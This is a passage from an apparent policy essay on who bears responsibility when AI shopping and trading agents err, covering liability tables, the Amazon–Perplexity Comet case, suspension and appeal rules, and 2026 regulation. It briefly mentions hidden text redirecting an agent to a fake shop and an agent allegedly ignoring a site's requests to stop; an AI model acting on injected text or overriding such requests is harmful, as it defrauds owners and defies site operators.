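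*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an operator is also responsible for how it designs its venue. On a social site such as Moltbook, an agent might pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents, and nobody could trace the strategy to one owner. But the operator chose to let agents interact without moderation, so a court could judge that choice as it would a developer's decision to leave out a content filter.

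Dividing the duty lets each party blame the others. In the Hugging Face case, responsibility was unusually clear because OpenAI was both owner and developer. When the owner and developer are separate companies, the law would have to make one of them compensate the victim first and let it recover the money from the others later.

### Who pays for the wrong headphones

Suppose the owner from the earlier example asks for headphones costing at most $200, and the purchase goes wrong. The same principle suggests the following division:

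| What went wrong | Who should pay first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $240 | The company that had to check the limit | A simple check would have stopped the payment |
| The agent buys a $199 coffee machine | The agent's provider | The instruction was clear |
| The agent buys headphones the owner dislikes | The owner | The owner never said what kind |
| Hidden text sends the agent to a fake shop | The shop, or its acquirer if the shop has vanished | The acquirer let the shop take cards |

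Current law does not fit this table well. US law caps a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but an owner who gave an agent the card has arguably authorised its purchases. Debit card rules are stricter on customers. If a customer hands a card to another person, that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank they no longer are. Courts have not settled how this applies to software.

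Who pays for an agent's mistakes affects how safe agents become. Suppose a provider could add a final check that costs two cents per purchase and cuts wrong purchases from 3% to 1%. If each mistake costs $30 to put right, the check saves an average of 60 cents per purchase (2% × $30). But if the owner always bears the loss, the provider pays the two cents and gains nothing except perhaps a better reputation.

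Disputes about what the owner asked for will often depend on the provider's logs. *Acting with AI* would let a court draw conclusions against the company that controlled the logs if they are missing or suspiciously selective. This seems fair because the owner usually has no other way to prove what happened.

Sellers use agents too, and are probably responsible for what those agents do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

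### Amazon's attempt to shut out Perplexity's agent

An operator with a duty to stop harmful agents also needs the power to exclude them. The most important US case on that power concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet assistant did not identify itself as an agent and ignored requests to stop. Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. On March 9, 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The appeals court put the order on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on August 4.

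The ruling depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as what to click. The browser then contacts Amazon from the user's computer. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court accepted that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had broken in.

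Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that Amazon can still bring other claims after the ruling, such as breach of its terms of service. The result might also differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts the website from its provider's servers, as the lamp buyer's agents did. The same request could therefore be legal when sent from an owner's laptop but legally risky when a provider sends it from its own servers.

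On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back with the district court. *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (Miller, 2026) reported a trial date of September 27, 2027, though the judge set it before the appeal ruling.

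The ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) says that US law generally recognises no duty to help rivals, and cites the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision against requiring companies to open their infrastructure. The paper argues that platforms should have a narrower duty to state explicitly how they treat agents.

### When the operator is also a competitor

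Amazon had some reasonable complaints. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that an earlier service could make it hard for customers to return products bought through accounts Perplexity managed. It also accused Perplexity of breaking a promise to keep agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms.

But Amazon also has an advertising business worth about $69 billion a year, and much of that money comes from ads that shoppers see while searching the store, as PPC Land explains. An agent that goes straight to the best headphones makes those ads less valuable. Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban aimed to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Both companies' arguments can be true, so an operator's word that it excluded an agent for safety is not enough.

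The appeals court was unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". If operators had a general duty to keep out dangerous agents, Amazon would have a stronger position in such a dispute, because it could describe excluding a rival as compliance.

Surveillance can also give an operator commercially valuable data. Suppose a marketplace demands each agent's spending limit to detect fraud. It could then show $199 headphones to an owner who had allowed $200, even though a $150 pair would have been just as good. A broker that collected its customers' trading instructions could trade ahead of them. An operator should therefore keep surveillance data away from the staff and software that set prices, rank products or trade.

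A few companies could decide which agents can work at all. An agent provider that failed Cloudflare's checks, for example, might lose access to many websites at once. A website can override its supplier's default, but a small shop probably won't.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and audit

How quickly an operator should act depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an alert is correct with probability *p*, a suspension prevents harm *H*, and it costs an innocent owner *C*. Suspension is worthwhile when:

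*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For the detector in the earlier calculation, *p* is about 2%, so the harm has to be at least 49 times the cost to an innocent owner. If a one-day suspension costs the owner $50, the threatened harm has to be about $2,450. If a permanent ban costs $5,000, the threshold is $245,000. An operator can therefore justify a short pause on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

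The owner should receive immediate notice of a pause, with enough detail to check the agent, such as "Your agent sent 50,000 requests in an hour" rather than "suspicious activity". The operator can describe the conduct without revealing the exact threshold. *Delegation Rights* would require platforms to log technical reasons whenever they reject or suspend a certified agent, and would make them liable for arbitrary exclusion or for favouring their own services in the name of security. Providers of high-risk agents might in return have to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help victims but make it harder for small companies to compete.

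The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful precedent. Online platforms have to give reasons when they suspend a user for breaking their rules, and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. They may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. The largest platforms also pay for an independent audit every year. But a six-month window for complaints does little to help an owner whose trading agent was stopped halfway through a pair of trades, so financial operators would need to decide appeals within minutes or hours.

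Explaining to customers why they lost access sometimes conflicts with the duty to report suspicious activity. A US bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, since a criminal could then move the money, so an innocent customer may lose an account without learning why. When an agent loses access, an independent reviewer could examine the confidential evidence and order the operator to restore it.

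Audits could detect favouritism that individual appeals would miss. An auditor might have the operator's own shopping agent and a rival's agent each send the same 1,000 requests. If the operator blocks five of its own agent's requests and 60 of the rival's, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the operator should have to explain it.

### What governments and regulators did in 2026

The Bank of England changed its position most clearly. For years it had insisted that existing rules were enough for AI, but in June Breeden said that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human check every action was unlikely to be realistic, as Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Bank was considering market-wide kill switches, new guardrails and a way for one bank to take over another's basic functions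 in an emergency. It had not decided who would have to watch for faulty agents.

Earlier that month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had called for tighter safeguards and said that agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight. In Australia, Reid and colleagues set out which organisations can act on each risk, and identified gaps that neither individual companies nor voluntary groups can close. They deliberately made no policy recommendations.

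In the US, the chip rule and the SEC's plan to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail address narrower questions, and neither deals specifically with AI agents.

In the EU, the main change is in liability. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software and AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that producers will be strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as a system keeps learning after release. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume a defect. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so it will not compensate someone whose agent made a bad trade. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

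The AI Act's monitoring rules apply mainly to uses it lists as high-risk, which leaves out most trading and shopping agents. Providers of high-risk systems must design tools for human oversight and tell customers how to use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act does not require customers to use those tools. It also criticises the Act for assuming that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions.
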